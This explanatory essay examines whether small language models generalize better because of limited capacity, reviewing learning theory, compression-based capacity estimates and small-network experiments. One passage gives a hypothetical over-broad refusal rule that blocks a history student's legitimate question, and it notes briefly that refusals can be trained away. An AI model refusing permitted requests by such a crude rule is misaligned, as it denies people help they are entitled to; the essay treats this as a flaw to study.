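# Does limited capacity make small AI models generalize, and is their safety training sturdier for it?

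## The idea and the terms it depends on

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. They vary widely in size, and a common argument holds that small ones have an advantage in how they learn. A model that cannot store every example it sees must store what the examples have in common, which also helps it handle new ones. The same reasoning extends to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A large model could memorize a long list of things to refuse, while a small one would have to learn the principle behind the list, and that principle ought to be harder to evade or weaken.

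Multiplication shows why the idea is appealing. The products of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 fill a table of a million entries. A pupil who memorized the table could answer every question in it but none outside it, such as 1,000 × 7. Another pupil, who learned the hundred products of single digits and the method of long multiplication, could multiply numbers of any length. If a pupil can remember only a few hundred entries and still answers correctly across the whole table, that pupil must have found the method or something equivalent.

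The argument depends heavily on the words "still answers correctly", because a pupil with a poor memory may instead get most of the million products wrong.

### Models, training and memory

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its *parameters*, or weights. To set them, a training program repeatedly gives the model a new passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

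The text that goes into this process is the *training data*. Developers hold back other text, the *test data*, to see how the model does on text it was not trained on. A model that does well on the training data and much worse on the test data has *overfitted*. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, by the researcher who blogs as infinitefaculty, illustrates this with a curve drawn through scattered points. A wiggly enough curve can pass through every point and still be far off between them, where a simpler curve that only comes close to the points would do better.

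*Memorization* means the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern supplies. For example, a model that recites a phone number must have stored it, because no pattern yields the digits. *Generalization* means correct behaviour on cases absent from training, using a pattern that the training cases share. A model could answer 7 × 8 correctly either way, and only testing it on products missing from the training data can show which it did. *Capacity* is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a model of a given size can store about its training data. It grows with the number of parameters.

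*Pre-training*, the main stage of training, covers trillions of tokens, many of them from the internet, and gives the model its language and most of its knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. *Safety training* also comes after pre-training, and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It generally changes the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of those parameters can train them further, for good or bad ends.

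### How large models are now

"Small" has no agreed meaning for language models. A workable limit is about 10 billion parameters, though many models are far smaller. Alibaba's Qwen family starts at half a billion, according to Red Hat (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was then the largest model with publicly available weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That is 5,600 times as many as the smallest Qwen model has. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose parameter counts. One exception is Grok 4.5, whose base model has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* (2026).

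Model sizes are often published as two numbers, the total parameters and the active ones. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The model is a "mixture of experts", a design that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in a survey of model architectures. Blocks of parameters, the experts, sit side by side, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The active count therefore measures how much computing each token takes. The total matters more for how much the model can store, because any of the experts can hold information.

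The typical model is much smaller than these. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), a summary of figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports a median size of 406 million parameters. The mean is 20.8 billion because a few very large models raise it.

### The classical argument

The idea that a learner with limited capacity must generalize is older than language models, and learning theory has a proof of one version of it. *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, a set of Oxford lecture notes by Kanade (2017), begins with a program that stores every training example with its answer and answers 0 for any other input. The program is right about every training example, but nobody would say it had learned anything. Kanade's explanation is that the program is as long as the data. A shorter program that still fit the data would be more likely to generalize, because there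 are few short programs and a wrong one is unlikely to fit by luck.

To make this exact, let a hypothesis be any rule that the learner could end up with, and let |H| be the number of such rules. Take a bad hypothesis, one that gives the wrong answer in at least a share ε of all cases. Its chance of getting one randomly drawn example right is at most 1 − ε. Its chance of getting m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so adding up their chances gives:

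chance that some bad hypothesis fits all m examples ≤ |H| · e^(−εm)

Suppose that "bad" means wrong at least 10% of the time, and that the learner sees 200 examples. A single bad rule then has about two chances in a billion of fitting them all. If the learner chooses among a million rules, the chance that any bad one fits them all is about 0.2%. If it chooses among a trillion, the formula gives a number above 2,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Picking one rule from a million takes about 20 bits, and picking one from a trillion takes about 40. A model described by fewer bits has fewer possible rules, so its guarantee is stronger. At a 10% error rate, each extra bit in the rule requires about seven more examples. A textbook chapter, *Occam's Razor*, covers the extreme case, in which the rule grows almost as long as the data and the number of examples that its theorem requires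 goes to infinity.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as a "means-ends" argument, in which a simpler set of hypotheses is better because it comes with better guarantees.

The guarantee assumes that the smaller set contains a rule that fits. Kun (2014) states that if the learner can find a fitting rule in either of two sets, the smaller set gives the stronger guarantee. When no rule in the set fits, a weaker theorem applies, which guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule in the set. For a very small learner, that rule may be poor, and the learner would then score about equally badly on training and test data.

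The fitting rule must also be possible to find, and a wider set of rules can make that easier. Kanade gives an example in which each case has n yes-or-no features. In the narrow set, each rule has three lists of conditions, and the answer is yes if every condition on at least one list holds. Writing down such a rule takes at most 6n bits. A wider set can express all the same rules in another form, but writing one down takes up to 8n³ bits. With 20 features that is 120 bits against 64,000, so the narrow set needs far fewer examples. But finding a fitting rule in the narrow set is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of features grows, while a fast method exists for the wider set.

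The formula also doesn't show that a learner with large capacity will fail. It counts the bad rules that could fit the data but leaves out how the learner chooses among the rules that fit. A training method that favors simple rules may do well even when the formula gives no useful guarantee, and very large networks do generalize, often better than small ones.

### Karpathy's version

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made a prominent argument of this kind about language models in July 2024 (reprinted in Willison 2024). He attributed the size of current models to wasteful training: "we're asking them to memorize the internet". He compared the training task to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary web pages from their first few words. The same pages contain demonstrations of thinking, but these are mixed with facts, and a model has to learn both.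 Karpathy expected that models would have to grow before they could shrink, because it would take large models to rewrite the training data to suit small ones.

Karpathy went further in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 podcast interview with Patel. People are bad at memorizing, he said, so "we're forced to find patterns in a more general sense". A language model can recite a random string that appeared only once or twice in its training, and he thinks so much memorized text is probably a distraction. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core, the part that holds methods of thinking and problem-solving. He guessed that a very good core might need only a billion parameters. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

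Karpathy's evidence is suggestive at best. He drew a comparison with people, but people differ from small networks in much besides memory, and elsewhere in the interview he warned against drawing on animal brains, which evolution shaped by a very different process. He also described, in a passage Willison excerpted, how AI coding agents kept misreading an unusual piece of software he was writing. He thought this was because they had "too much memory" of how programmers typically do things. He may be right, but the anecdote includes no smaller model for comparison, and one that had learned from the same internet would also have seen mostly typical code.

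Karpathy's proposal also differs from the simple argument in that he does not expect a model to reason better merely because it is smaller. He blames the training data, which he described as mostly garbage and which takes a big model to compress. His remedy is better data, followed by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. He told Patel that almost every small model today is "almost certainly distilled". On this account, the billion-parameter core would get much of its ability from a larger model. Karpathy also wanted the core to keep some basic knowledge, since a model that had to look up everything could not think in its head.

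His description of the trend has held up less well. He said in 2025 that the leading models had grown and then become smaller again. Among open models, at least, the largest have since grown. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at one trillion parameters early in the year, and its successor was nearly three times as large by July. This fits his 2024 expectation that models would grow before they shrank, but doesn't show whether they will shrink.

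### Three separate claims

People who say that limited capacity is good for a model may mean that small models memorize less, that they generalize better, or that their safety training is sturdier. The first claim follows almost directly from limited capacity, because a model with less room can store less. The other two claims do not follow from the first.

A general rule takes up capacity too, so a small learner may not have room for one. A pupil with space for fifty entries cannot hold the hundred single-digit products, let alone the method of long multiplication, and may do best by learning the fifty products that come up most often in tests. That pupil memorizes very little and barely generalizes. A pupil with plenty of space can hold the method and thousands of products besides, and the stored products need not interfere with the method. As infinitefaculty points out, a network can fit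 the oddities in its data and still apply the shared pattern to new cases that do not closely resemble them. Storing oddities can even protect the pattern. A learner that stores penguins as an exception can leave its general rule about birds unchanged, when it might have spoiled the rule by making penguins fit.

In safety training, a compact rule may also be the wrong rule. Suppose every harmful request in the training examples names a weapon. "Refuse if the request names a weapon" is short, fits all the examples and applies to any new request. But a model following it would refuse a student of military history who asks about a weapon by name, and would answer someone who describes a bomb without using the word. Limited capacity pushes a model towards some short rule, and whether that rule is the one the developers intended depends largely on their examples. Even in ordinary tasks, simpler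 rules do not always generalize better, as infinitefaculty notes, citing work by Harshay Shah and collaborators.

"Sturdier" can also mean either that a model's refusals carry over to new wordings and new kinds of request, or that they survive further training. A model can have one of these properties without the other. It could refuse a harmful request in every phrasing anyone thinks of and still stop refusing after a short run of contrary examples, because further training changes the parameters that produce the refusal. Limited capacity might even make refusals less likely to survive further training. If a small model has to use the same few parameters for many purposes, training it on something unrelated is more likely to disturb its refusals.

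## How much a model can store, and what happens when the data exceed it

The argument from limited capacity assumes that a small model runs out of room for its training examples and a large one does not. Checking this requires knowing how many bits a parameter can hold and how many bits the training data would take up. Researchers estimate both by treating language models as compression programs.

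### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a passage in as few bits as possible. A standard method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens. Each token gets a slice as wide as the probability that the model gives it. The sender keeps the slice of the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the passage. Any number inside the final slice identifies the passage, because the receiver can use the model to retrace each division. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final slice is 1/64 wide, and picking it out takes about 6 bits. In general:

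code length in bits = −log₂(probability that the model gives to the text)

When a language model is used to compress text, a token it gives probability 1/2 adds one bit to the code, and a token it gives probability 1/1,000 adds about ten. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the expected code length is the quantity a model's training reduces as its predictions improve. Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, while the common compression program gzip compressed it to 32.3%.

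Those percentages leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. *Description length* counts both parts, with L standing for length in bits:

description length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

The multiplication table from 0 to 999 shows how this works. Every product in it is below 2²⁰, so each takes 20 bits to write down. Suppose a program for long multiplication takes 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of code. A plain list is the shorter way to transmit 50 products, at 1,000 bits. At 100 products, the list and the program are the same length. For the full million, the list takes 20 million bits, while the program still takes 2,000.

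Now suppose the sender has to transmit 10,000 products from a table in which 1% of the entries are misprints. The program gets 100 of them wrong, so the sender adds a list of exceptions. Each exception needs about 14 bits to identify the entry and 20 bits for the misprinted value. The program and the exceptions together take 5,400 bits, compared with 200,000 for listing every product. The shortest description therefore contains both a rule and some memorized items.

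Delétang and colleagues applied this accounting to real models, counting two bytes for each parameter. A model with 3.2 million parameters compressed the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its size, or 17.7% with the model included. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, compressed it to 8.9%, but the total was about 1,409% with the model included because its parameters take up 14 gigabytes. For the models they trained themselves, each amount of data had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved.

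This calculation counts 16 bits for every parameter, whatever the parameter has learned, so it is a weaker argument for small models than it looks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a *prequential* code, which sends no parameters. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and already share the inputs, such as a set of pictures. The sender transmits the first block of answers, both sides train on it, and the improved network then encodes the next block. The total message is longer than it would have been if the finished network had encoded all the answers, and this excess, called the regret, replaces L(model). Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on a form of the network's description length.

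A network with many parameters can have a small regret if it quickly learns to predict each new block of data well. Its description is then short even though its capacity is large. In tests on two standard image datasets, the networks' regret correlated with their generalization error at above 0.9. Some of that agreement is expected, because the regret comes largely from predictions on examples the network has not yet trained on.

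### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used code lengths to measure what a model has stored. They divide a model's information about its training data into two parts. *Unintended memorization* is information about the particular data set, which is memorization in the sense used here. Generalization is information about the process that produced the data. To separate them, they compare the trained model with a reference that stands for the general pattern:

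memorized bits = code length under the reference − code length under the trained model, or zero if this is negative

A seven-digit phone number takes about 23 bits to encode using a reference model that has never seen it. If the trained model gives the number a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes only one bit, so the trained model holds about 22 bits of information about the number. The statement 7 × 8 = 56 would add almost nothing to this total, because any competent reference model also predicts the answer.

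For ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference. A weak reference misses some general patterns, and the measure then counts these as memorization. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by first training models on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token takes 11 bits, so a string takes exactly 704 bits, and no model can use fewer on average for strings it has not seen. Any saving on the training strings must come from having stored them. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 unseen strings and found less than a quarter of a bit of apparent memorization in each.

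The next step is to train copies of a model on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of memorized bits at first grows with the set, because the model stores nearly everything, and then levels off at the model's capacity. For the models that Morris and colleagues trained, which follow the design of OpenAI's GPT series, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore store about 5,100 strings of the kind that Tan and colleagues used. The version of the work presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate.

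Morris and colleagues found that doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount each parameter could store by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Most of the extra memory therefore held no information about the training data.

The plateau also depends on how long training lasts. Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The increases were shrinking but had not stopped. Such figures are best read as the amount stored with a particular training method, which may be less than the network could hold.

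### How far the estimates agree

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier estimated, in *Physics of Language Models*, that models can store about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer, then used the accuracy of each model's answers to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models took about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk text, models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk.

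Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the usual finding that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They searched for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, varying its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which has one row of parameters for each vocabulary item. The vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and in the largest test the table held 99% of all parameters. When they counted every parameter, storage was nearly constant at just over 2 bits per parameter for all but the smaller sets of facts.

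Two other groups measured much lower values. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks on random strings of zeros and ones, some of which appeared far more often than others. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, gave small networks arithmetic-style questions with random answers.

| Study | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter |
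|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures per fact | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token strings, longest training | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |
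| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 |

The studies differ in training time, network design and what counts as stored, so there is probably no single correct number. Nguyen and colleagues count a string only when the network predicts at least 90% of its digits, while Morris and colleagues also count partial savings. Most of the networks were also tiny by current standards, so applying the results to models with billions of parameters is an extrapolation. Still, the estimates all fall between half a bit and 4 bits, which is close enough for the calculation further on.

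### What happens when the data do not fit

Random strings have no underlying rule for a model to learn, so when they exceed its capacity, some stay unlearned. Nguyen and colleagues found that their networks memorized the strings roughly in order of frequency, and that larger networks memorized more of the rare ones. Larger networks also needed fewer presentations of a given string. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, was trained on one set of strings and then switched to a new set, and it learned some of the new strings from a single presentation. This fits Karpathy's remark about language models reciting random strings.

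Overloading a model can also reduce how much it stores. Tan and colleagues trained *adapters*, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model stored 93% of the information in 1,600 random strings and 54% of that in 3,200. With 6,400 strings, it stored nothing measurable. The measure counts nothing for a string until its code length drops below 704 bits, so the adapter may have partly learned many strings without getting any below that threshold.

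The results were different for ordinary text, which does contain patterns. Morris and colleagues trained models on text samples of increasing size. As the information in a sample approached the model's capacity, the model's test loss (its average code length on test data) rose. Once the sample exceeded capacity, test loss fell rapidly and unintended memorization decreased. This is a form of double descent, which also occurs when researchers vary the size of the model. Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins when capacity is full, but most researchers use that word for a network that generalizes long after it has fitted a fixed training set. Here the change appeared across separate models trained on different amounts of text.

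Morris and colleagues offer an explanation very close to the argument from limited capacity. A model that can no longer memorize data points one by one is "forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity", and this produces generalization. They call this "one theory", which seems about right. The turning point came where the data outgrew the model, as the theory predicts. But a larger sample also gives a model more evidence about the pattern, which would help even a model with unlimited capacity, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

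Even if the theory is correct, it favors a smaller model only within a certain range of model and data sizes. Suppose a data set holds 10 million bits of information. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 2 million parameters has room for 7.2 million bits and is past the turning point. A model with 3 million has room for 10.8 million and is close to the worst position, so the smaller model might well do better on new text. We can infer little from this comparison about a model with 300 million parameters, or about a data set far too large for either model to hold.

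Basareh and colleagues found more direct evidence that networks save space by using rules. They tested facts with a regular structure as well as random ones. In one set, every relation was symmetric, so if A was B's sibling, B was also A's sibling. In another, one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". For sets of 360 facts or more, networks could learn the structured facts with less width than they needed for the random ones.

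This advantage appeared only when Basareh and colleagues tuned the training procedure thoroughly. When they adjusted just the learning rate and the batch size, structured facts needed as wide a network as random facts did. Limited capacity was apparently not enough to make the networks find the rule, and they also needed a training method that put it within reach. The test measured accuracy on facts that the networks had trained on, so it shows more compact storage. That would probably help with new facts, but the researchers did not test it here.

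### Small and large models are both past capacity

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens it reads. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same data could store about one bit for every 4,200 tokens.

Storing the text exactly would take far more. Chinchilla's 8.3% compression rate on Wikipedia is about 0.66 bits per character, or 2.7 bits per token if a token averages four characters. This is the information left over after a strong model has used the patterns it learned. The figure is rough and probably too low for the web at large, because Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia text. On this estimate, the 15 trillion tokens contain about 40 trillion bits that general patterns don't account for, which is 1,400 times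 the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model and 11,000 times that of the smaller one.

The choice of estimate hardly matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which infers a model's size from the facts it knows, gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At either end of that range, both models have less than a thousandth of the capacity they would need. Even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have only about 0.67 bits per token for the same text, a quarter of what it would need. In practice, models probably store less than these figures allow, because much of their training text appears only a few times.

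A model could have room for an encyclopedia's facts and still be unable to hold more than a tiny part of its training text word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain, but they count only facts and assume that the model sees each one often enough during training. Most of the information in a text is in its exact wording and in details that nobody would look up.

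Neither a small language model nor a large one can store all its pre-training data, so both have to rely mostly on what the examples share. Limited capacity therefore cannot by itself explain why a small model would learn rules and a large one would not. The degree of shortage might matter, since the 1-billion-parameter model has an eighth of the larger model's capacity and has to economize more, but it also has less room for rules.

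Results from Delétang and colleagues also suggest that the extra capacity helps. They used three sizes of Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs. The 1-billion-parameter model compressed the data to 62.2% of their original size, the 7-billion model to 54.7% and the 70-billion model to 48.0%. The models are very unlikely to have memorized these images, so the larger ones were better at finding patterns in unfamiliar data. However, larger models usually get more training too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

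Fine-tuning data sets are much smaller than those used in pre-training. A set of 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each, at 2.7 bits per token, holds about 5.4 million bits. A model with 1 billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, though pre-training has already used much of that capacity. Adapters allow a cleaner comparison because they start with nothing stored. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, nearly fifteen times the size of this data set. Even a small model would therefore probably have room to memorize its safety examples, rather than being forced to learn the principle behind them.

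A model does not necessarily use all its capacity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 three-digit additions, using an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could store about 4.4 million bits. After training, it held only about 193 bits specific to the examples, less than a tenth of a bit for each, while accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%. In a second task, they planted random two-digit codes among the training examples. The codes could not be worked out from any rule, and the adapter stored 92% of their information.

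The model evidently stored what it could not predict any other way and left most of its remaining capacity unused. It could already do most of the additions before fine-tuning, which must have made the rule easy to use. A model that does not yet have the right rule, as may happen with a new kind of refusal, might memorize more.

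## Tests of the idea on very small networks

Researchers can test whether limited capacity leads to rules by training very small networks from scratch. They can choose every training example and compare several sizes with little compute. A language model already trained on much of the internet is a poor subject for this test, because it may have learned the rule before the experiment begins. The work on small networks grew partly out of an older debate about how children learn language.

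### "Less is more" in language learning

The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn languages well partly because their minds are limited, a hypothesis called "less is more". According to *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2017), the hypothesis holds that learners with little memory have trouble storing and retrieving rare or inconsistent forms, so they settle on the common form and use it regularly. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) cites evidence that children, unlike adults, tend to regularize inconsistent input, and that adults learn artificial languages better after starting with simplified examples. But children differ from adults in many ways besides memory, so memory may not explain why they regularize more.

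The best-known demonstration comes from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman invented a small English-like language in which verbs agree with their subjects even when a relative clause separates them, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". He then trained a recurrent network to predict each next word. Such a network reads one word at a time, and its only memory of earlier words is the internal state it feeds back into itself.

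The network failed when it had its full memory and the full language from the start. It made agreement errors even on its training sentences. Elman then erased the feedback after every third or fourth word, so that the network could use only a few words at a time. He lengthened this window in stages and finally removed the limit. The first stage took 12 passes through the data, but the later stages went quickly, and by the end the network predicted well on both old and new sentences. Giving the network full memory but starting it on simple sentences worked equally well.

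In Elman's explanation, the short window filtered out the long sentences, in which several grammatical patterns interact, and left short ones from which the network could learn to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Those distinctions then guided its later learning.

He also described a case where starting small does harm. The function "exclusive or" outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the case with both inputs on is missing until late in training, a network typically learns plain "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot correct itself. Like the rule about naming weapons, plain "or" is a simple but wrong rule that fits every example seen so far.

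Rohde and Plaut (1997) had trouble reproducing Elman's main result. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, they trained similar networks on six versions of such a language. Across 240 runs, networks that started with the full language did better overall, and starting with simple sentences was not better for any of the six versions. They then copied Elman's training settings as closely as they could. Starting with the full language still worked better, though both methods did far worse than with Rohde and Plaut's own settings. They did find that starting with simple sentences helped with one contrived language, which consisted entirely of complex sentences whose main and relative clauses were unrelated.

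Rohde and Plaut's explanation was that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without being forced to. Their 1997 experiments changed only the order of the sentences. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), they reported that limited memory was unnecessary too. Both the ordering and the memory limit became a hindrance as the language became more like English, with added constraints on meaning such as which animals can do what.

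Even if Elman was right, his result would be weak evidence about capacity as the term is used here, because his network had the same number of weights throughout and he restricted only how many earlier words it could use. A network's memory for context can be short or long whether it has billions of weights or very few. Limiting that memory may still be useful. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports a benefit for language learning in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

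The networks in this debate were also too small to memorize their data under either method. Rohde and Plaut's had 6,936 weights and trained on sets of 10,000 sentences. At 3.6 bits per weight, 6,936 weights can store about 25,000 bits, or 2.5 bits per sentence.

### Single-digit arithmetic at four sizes

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) varied network size directly. They trained four networks from scratch with nanoGPT, Karpathy's compact public code for training GPT-style models. Three had a single layer, with about 1,500, 5,300 and 20,000 parameters. The fourth had six layers and 10.6 million parameters.

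The 196 training problems were every addition and subtraction of two single digits except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. Barron and White tested each network ten times on each of the four withheld problems, because a network that picks its output at random from its own probabilities can answer differently each time. The smallest network got all 40 trials right, and the other three got none. Those three scored 98% on both additions and subtractions, so they answered every training problem correctly and missed only the withheld ones.

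A second task had no rule to find. Barron and White trained the networks on 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y", then tested how many each network could complete. The smallest network completed 8.2%, while the others completed 100%. In a third experiment, the networks trained on arithmetic and capitals together.

| Parameters | Arithmetic alone: withheld trials correct | Capitals alone: recalled | Both tasks: additions / subtractions correct | Both tasks: capitals recalled | Both tasks: withheld trials correct |
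|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,500 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 31.2% / 39.4% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |
| about 5,300 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 95% / 97% | 87.6% | 0 of 40 |
| about 20,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% / 98% | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% / 98% | 100% | 0 of 40 |

The parameter counts are for arithmetic alone. The other versions are slightly larger because they need more characters.

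Barron and White conclude that small models have to learn the structure of their training data because they cannot store it word for word, while larger models have room to memorize it and do that instead. Taken alone, the arithmetic result confirms the argument from limited capacity about as directly as one result could, but it is a very small result.

### How much the arithmetic result shows

The 40 trials cover only four different problems, and two of those have the same answer. A network could get them right without learning a method of addition. If it had learned 5 + 6 = 11 and 5 + 8 = 13, it could get 5 + 7 = 12 by interpolating between them.

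Barron and White tested the smallest network on problems with numbers up to 19, leaving out those that used only single digits. It got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. The test was harsh, since the network had never seen a two-digit number as an input, but a pupil who had learned to add by carrying could have done the additions. They call the network's success "narrow extrapolation within the training domain" and say it is not evidence of generalization. This reading is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about small models learning underlying rules.

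The choice of network also matters, because the smallest one is only just large enough for its task. Barron and White started with a minimal network and widened it until it could learn basic arithmetic. The next size up has more than three times as many parameters, and we don't know what happens in between. They also recorded each network's best score from checks made every 250 steps over 30,000 steps of training, and these checks included the withheld problems. This favors any network that gets the withheld problems right only some of the time. However, the smallest network reached a perfect score at several points and the larger ones never did, so the choice of checkpoint cannot explain the whole difference. The 5,300-parameter network briefly got a couple of the withheld additions right early in training, then got them wrong again.

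Differences in training could also have explained the pattern. *Regularization* means techniques that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. At first, only the largest network was trained with either. Barron and White retrained all four networks with the same weight decay and no dropout, and the pattern on the withheld problems was identical.

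The largest network's failure is difficult to interpret because its learning rate was also a thousand times lower than the others'. Networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes generalize very late, so Barron and White gave it a much longer run of 1.5 million steps, but they also cut its learning rate to a tenth, and it still got nothing right. The two middle networks are better evidence because they had the same number of layers and the same training settings as the smallest one and differed from it mainly in width.

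It is unclear whether the smallest network lacked room for the table. The answer to a single-digit addition or subtraction carries about 4 bits of information, so 196 answers take about 800 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could have stored more than 5,000 bits. However, a slightly larger version of it could not spell 50 capitals of seven letters, which takes about 1,400 bits at 4 bits per letter. This suggests a much lower capacity. By that rough count, the larger version stored less than 0.7 bits per parameter, which would give the arithmetic network space for about 1,000 bits at most. The table may have almost filled that space or not quite fitted, so Barron and White's explanation remains possible.

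Barron and White's third experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that limited capacity makes networks generalize. The second-smallest network, trained on both capitals and addition, could not hold everything. It forgot roughly an eighth of the capitals and got a few of its training sums wrong. The shortage of space should have pushed it to learn a rule for addition, because that would have freed capacity for capitals. Barron and White make this point and report that the network did not learn one. The smallest network lost most of its arithmetic as well as its success on the withheld problems.

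In the joint experiment, only the smallest network lost an ability it had, and it clearly had too little capacity. The three larger networks had already failed on the withheld problems when trained on arithmetic alone, so adding the capitals could not have made them worse at those problems. Barron and White still interpret the result as a sign that memorization and generalization are incompatible when a network trains on both kinds of task at once. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) attributes such trade-offs in earlier computational models to their limited capacity, since systems with spare capacity can learn both particular episodes and general rules.

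### Rules that stop at the edge of the training data

The smallest arithmetic network apparently learned something between a list of answers and a general method. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) shows how common such halfway rules can be. Its networks have about a million parameters and read strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]{})". In one of the two tasks, the network must find the most deeply nested bracket and list the opening brackets on the way to it.

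A computer program generated new strings throughout training, so a network almost never saw the same one twice and gained nothing from memorizing them. Valle and Reid trained networks only on strings of 32 bracket pairs nested 16 deep. These networks learned a rule that gave the right answer for 99.8% of new strings of the same kind, but for only 34.9% of strings of other lengths and 0.0% of strings of other depths.

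More varied training data helped a great deal. When Valle and Reid trained networks of the same size on many depths and held back others at random, accuracy on the missing depths averaged 93.6%. It was 50.9% when the missing depths were the greatest ones, so the networks still had difficulty going beyond the range of their training data. Training them to write out intermediate steps raised accuracy on the greatest depths to 66.7%, but lowered it from 39.6% to 21.6% on the shallowest strings, which take more steps to work through.

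Valle and Reid also varied the size of the network. For strings of a given length, there was a fairly sharp size threshold below which networks could not do the task at the depths they had trained on. Generalizing to new depths was at least as hard. If limited capacity pushed networks towards the general rule, the smallest networks able to do the task should have been the best at new depths, but Valle and Reid do not report this.

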